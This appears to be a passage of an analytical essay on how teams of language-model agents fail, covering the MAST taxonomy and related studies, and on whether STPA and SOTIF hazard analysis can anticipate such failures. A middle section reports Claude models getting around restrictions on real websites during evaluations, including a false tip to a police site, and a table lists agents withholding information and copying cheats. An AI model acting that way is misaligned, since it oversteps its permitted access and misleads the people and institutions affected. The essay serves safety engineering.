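For teams of language-model agents, the closest thing to an accident record is the trace, a log of the agents' messages and actions. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used traces to build MAST, a list of 14 ways that these teams fail. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems without a starting list of failures, and continued until they found no new kinds.

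Three people then labelled 15 traces in three rounds of five, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88 in the final rounds, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then applied the finished list to all 1,642 traces in a larger collection from seven systems. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77, and it missed about 23% of the failures they had marked.

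| Group | Failure modes and their shares |
|---|---|
| System design | Repeating a step (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), breaking the task's instructions (11.8%), losing earlier context (2.8%), acting outside a role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
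| Checking | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of failures rather than how often a run fails. In one trace, an agent responsible for a phone app had the required username format but did not send it to its supervisor. The supervisor did not request it, and the logins kept failing.

Only two of the modes, ignoring another agent and withholding information, strictly need a second agent, and together they account for less than 3% of the total. A single agent can repeat a step or act against its own reasoning. The group called "misalignment between agents" is therefore a poor measure of how many failures come from interaction. Some interaction failures appear in the other groups, such as when a checker approves another agent's bad work.

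Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from the design of the team and not just from weak models. They tested this on ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. With the same language model, clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4%, and an extra check against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6%, but many tasks still failed.

MAST counts any run that misses its goal as a failure, whether or not it harms anyone. A game with a bug counts, but a double payment might not if the task was to pay every invoice. The models it covers are also old, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's list of failure types to newer models and found wrong checks in many successful runs too, so an engineer can't treat every item on the list as a hazard. Wrong checks appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful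 ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B.

The high agreement between annotators may also be hard to reproduce. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators used four categories derived from MAST and reached a kappa of only 0.62 on the main category of each failure. In about 74% of cases, all three picked the same step as the place to intervene. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models acting as judges can disagree about the cause.

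### Failures outside the agent

A second taxonomy covers everything an agent depends on, not just teams of agents. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts failure records into 65 types, using 397 records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. Two people labelling independently agreed with kappas between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on the sample and the label.

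In the GitHub records, 51.7% of the failures came mainly from the agent and 47.5% from something outside it. The most common type was the failure of an external tool or service, which made up 26.3% of failures on GitHub but 2.8% in the research papers. Planning failures made up 0.7% on GitHub and 8.1% in the papers. Li and colleagues warn that neither source gives the true rate of each type of failure. Developers can easily report a broken connection, but they may never notice a poor plan that produced a passable result.

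Only 0.8% of the GitHub failures were labelled "mixed", meaning that an agent and its surroundings contributed together. This doesn't show that interaction failures are rare, because the method made them hard to find. Before anyone classified the records, a language model split each one into steps that each contained a single fault, and people then checked the boundaries between steps. That process would probably miss a harmful combination with no fault in it, like the double payment.

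The taxonomies also cover different failures. In Li and colleagues' mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that keep information private and found failures that MAST does not cover, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a needed ability. Some MAST failures, including a lost conversation history, do not arise in that setting because the agents share no history.

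New kinds of failure seem to appear slowly within one field. Li and colleagues stopped adding to their list of 65 failure types and applied it to 69 failures from 12 later papers, and 68 of them fitted an existing type. An analyst can use the list as a reminder of what to look for, but this result doesn't mean the analyst can tell which types will occur in a new system.

### An agent that worked around restrictions

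Anthropic described a different sort of failure in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

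Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An STPA analyst could have arrived at the same safeguard by writing down the hazard "a model under test can act on a real system" and reversing it, without having to predict a tip about a murder. Predicting how a model would get around a particular restriction would have been much harder.

The following table gives a judgement of how well each method can represent the failures in these records:

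| Failure | STPA | SOTIF |
|---|---|---|
| An outside service stops working | Well: a command or its feedback gets lost | Poorly: this is a fault, which other standards cover |
| One agent withholds what another needs | Well: missing feedback leaves the second agent with a wrong process model | With difficulty: nobody has specified what the first agent should pass on |
| A checker approves bad work | Well: an approval is unsafe in that context | Well: testers can set a limit on wrong approvals and measure them |
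| An agent acts against its own reasoning | With difficulty: the analyst can list the bad action but not explain it | Partly: testers can measure the rate, but struggle to list the triggers |
| An agent gets around a restriction | With difficulty: the diagram may omit the route the agent finds | With difficulty: the agent leaves the domain that engineers analysed |

STPA suits failures in which an agent lacks information or nobody has the job of checking, and SOTIF suits failures that testers can count. Both have trouble with behaviour that a learned component's instructions and information don't explain, and with behaviour that can start after a small change in wording, such as copying a teammate's cheat. The first row of the table covers ordinary reliability engineering, which Li and colleagues' records suggest a company should not neglect.

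### Tests of the methods themselves

Describing a failure afterwards is much easier than finding it beforehand. Researchers have mostly compared hazard analysis methods with each other rather than checking their results against later accidents. For example, the 2016 experiment with students measured how thorough STPA was, which does not show how many of the listed hazards would have led to harm.

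Sulaman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis to the same forward collision avoidance system for cars and concluded that the two methods gave similar results. This counts against the claim that lists of component failures miss much of what STPA finds. But the study was qualitative and covered only one system, and the researchers had already published their STPA results before the comparison, so ideas from one analysis may have carried over to the other.

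Most evidence from machine learning concerns whether people find the methods usable. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 practitioners about their first reactions to the same two methods. The researchers concluded that both could usefully structure work on social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. First reactions can't show whether a method finds real failures. Kroll and colleagues, two of whom worked on that study, cite it as evidence that practitioners struggle to connect controls on single components with hazards of the whole system.

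In *Beyond the ML Model*, a case study published the same year, Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to text-to-image systems. They looked at how developers prepare the data and combine the image model with other models, and at how people use the result. The analyses found a broad range of possible failures, including some that came from interactions between models or between development teams. The study shows that the methods can produce plausible hazards for a compound system, but it does not show how many of those hazards would have occurred or how many others the analysts missed.

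None of the studies of agents described here recorded a hazard analysis in advance and then checked it against the failures that occurred. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closest. It examined agents that estimate probabilities together under different arrangements, and matched three failures to MAST after they had happened. In the first, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the second, later agents gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. The third did not fit any single MAST mode cleanly. The paper concludes that predicting such failures from the design alone "appears feasible", but this has yet to be tested.

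Such a test would not be especially difficult. One group of analysts could spend 40 hours applying hazard analysis to the design of the invoice pipeline, then seal its list of predicted failures. A second group could do the same without a formal method. The company would then run the unchanged pipeline on thousands of simulated invoices and count how many of the failures each group had predicted. The pipeline has to stay unchanged because acting on a good analysis would prevent the failures it predicted.

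Suppose the first group lists 100 scenarios and the pipeline fails in 20 distinct ways, 15 of which are on the list. The group has then predicted 75% of the observed failures. The other 85 scenarios may be false alarms, or they may be too rare to appear in the test. A third group, unaware of who wrote each prediction, would have to decide what counts as a match, because a prediction as vague as "the reader makes a mistake" would match too many failures. The disagreements over MAST labels suggest that deciding this would be the hardest part.

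Without such tests, the case for using STPA and SOTIF on agent systems rests on the quality of the questions they lead analysts to ask and on experience with other kinds of systems. That is enough reason to try them when a serious mistake would be worse than spending a few days on analysis, but not to assume that a long list of hazards is complete.

### When a passed analysis looks like a safe system

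Kroll and colleagues broadly favour STAMP, the theory behind STPA, but warn about how organisations may use it. An analysis is valid only inside the boundary its analysts drew. Kroll and colleagues argue that the more detail analysts add inside that boundary, the greater the risk that "passing a STAMP analysis is taken for a safe system". They also leave open whether the method needs changes for components that developers specify through examples instead of rules.

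Evidence from one system can mislead when it is applied to another, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the airliner had already worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

An older objection is that safety measures can cause accidents by making a system more complicated. Kroll and colleagues attribute it to the sociologist Charles Perrow, but they agree with Leveson's reply that an added control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Removing the hazard is better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity.

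The usual answer to the worry about false confidence is that the analysis must continue while the system is in operation. ISO 21448 requires monitoring after release, and the NTSB lists continual checking of existing safeguards as one of four parts of a safety management system. Uber's cameras could have supported such checks in Tempe, but the company used them infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation.

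Monitoring changes little if nobody has to act on the results. Kroll and colleagues point to the error budgets that large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and they delay new features if a service exceeds the limit. Managers can often override the rule, but it is designed to make that difficult. The invoice company could agree to stop automatic payments after two payments to the wrong supplier in a month. It would have to set a much lower limit for harms it can't reverse.

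Each incident can also test the analysis. If the company pays the wrong supplier, it should check whether that scenario was on its list. If it was, either the safeguard failed or nobody built it, as with the pedestrians Uber had anticipated. If it was not, the analysts need to find out whether they left a connection off the diagram or overlooked a situation, and then repeat the later steps. Near misses are particularly useful because analysts can make these checks before anyone gets hurt. A false tip that ends up in a spam folder is a useful near miss if somebody notices it within days instead of two months.
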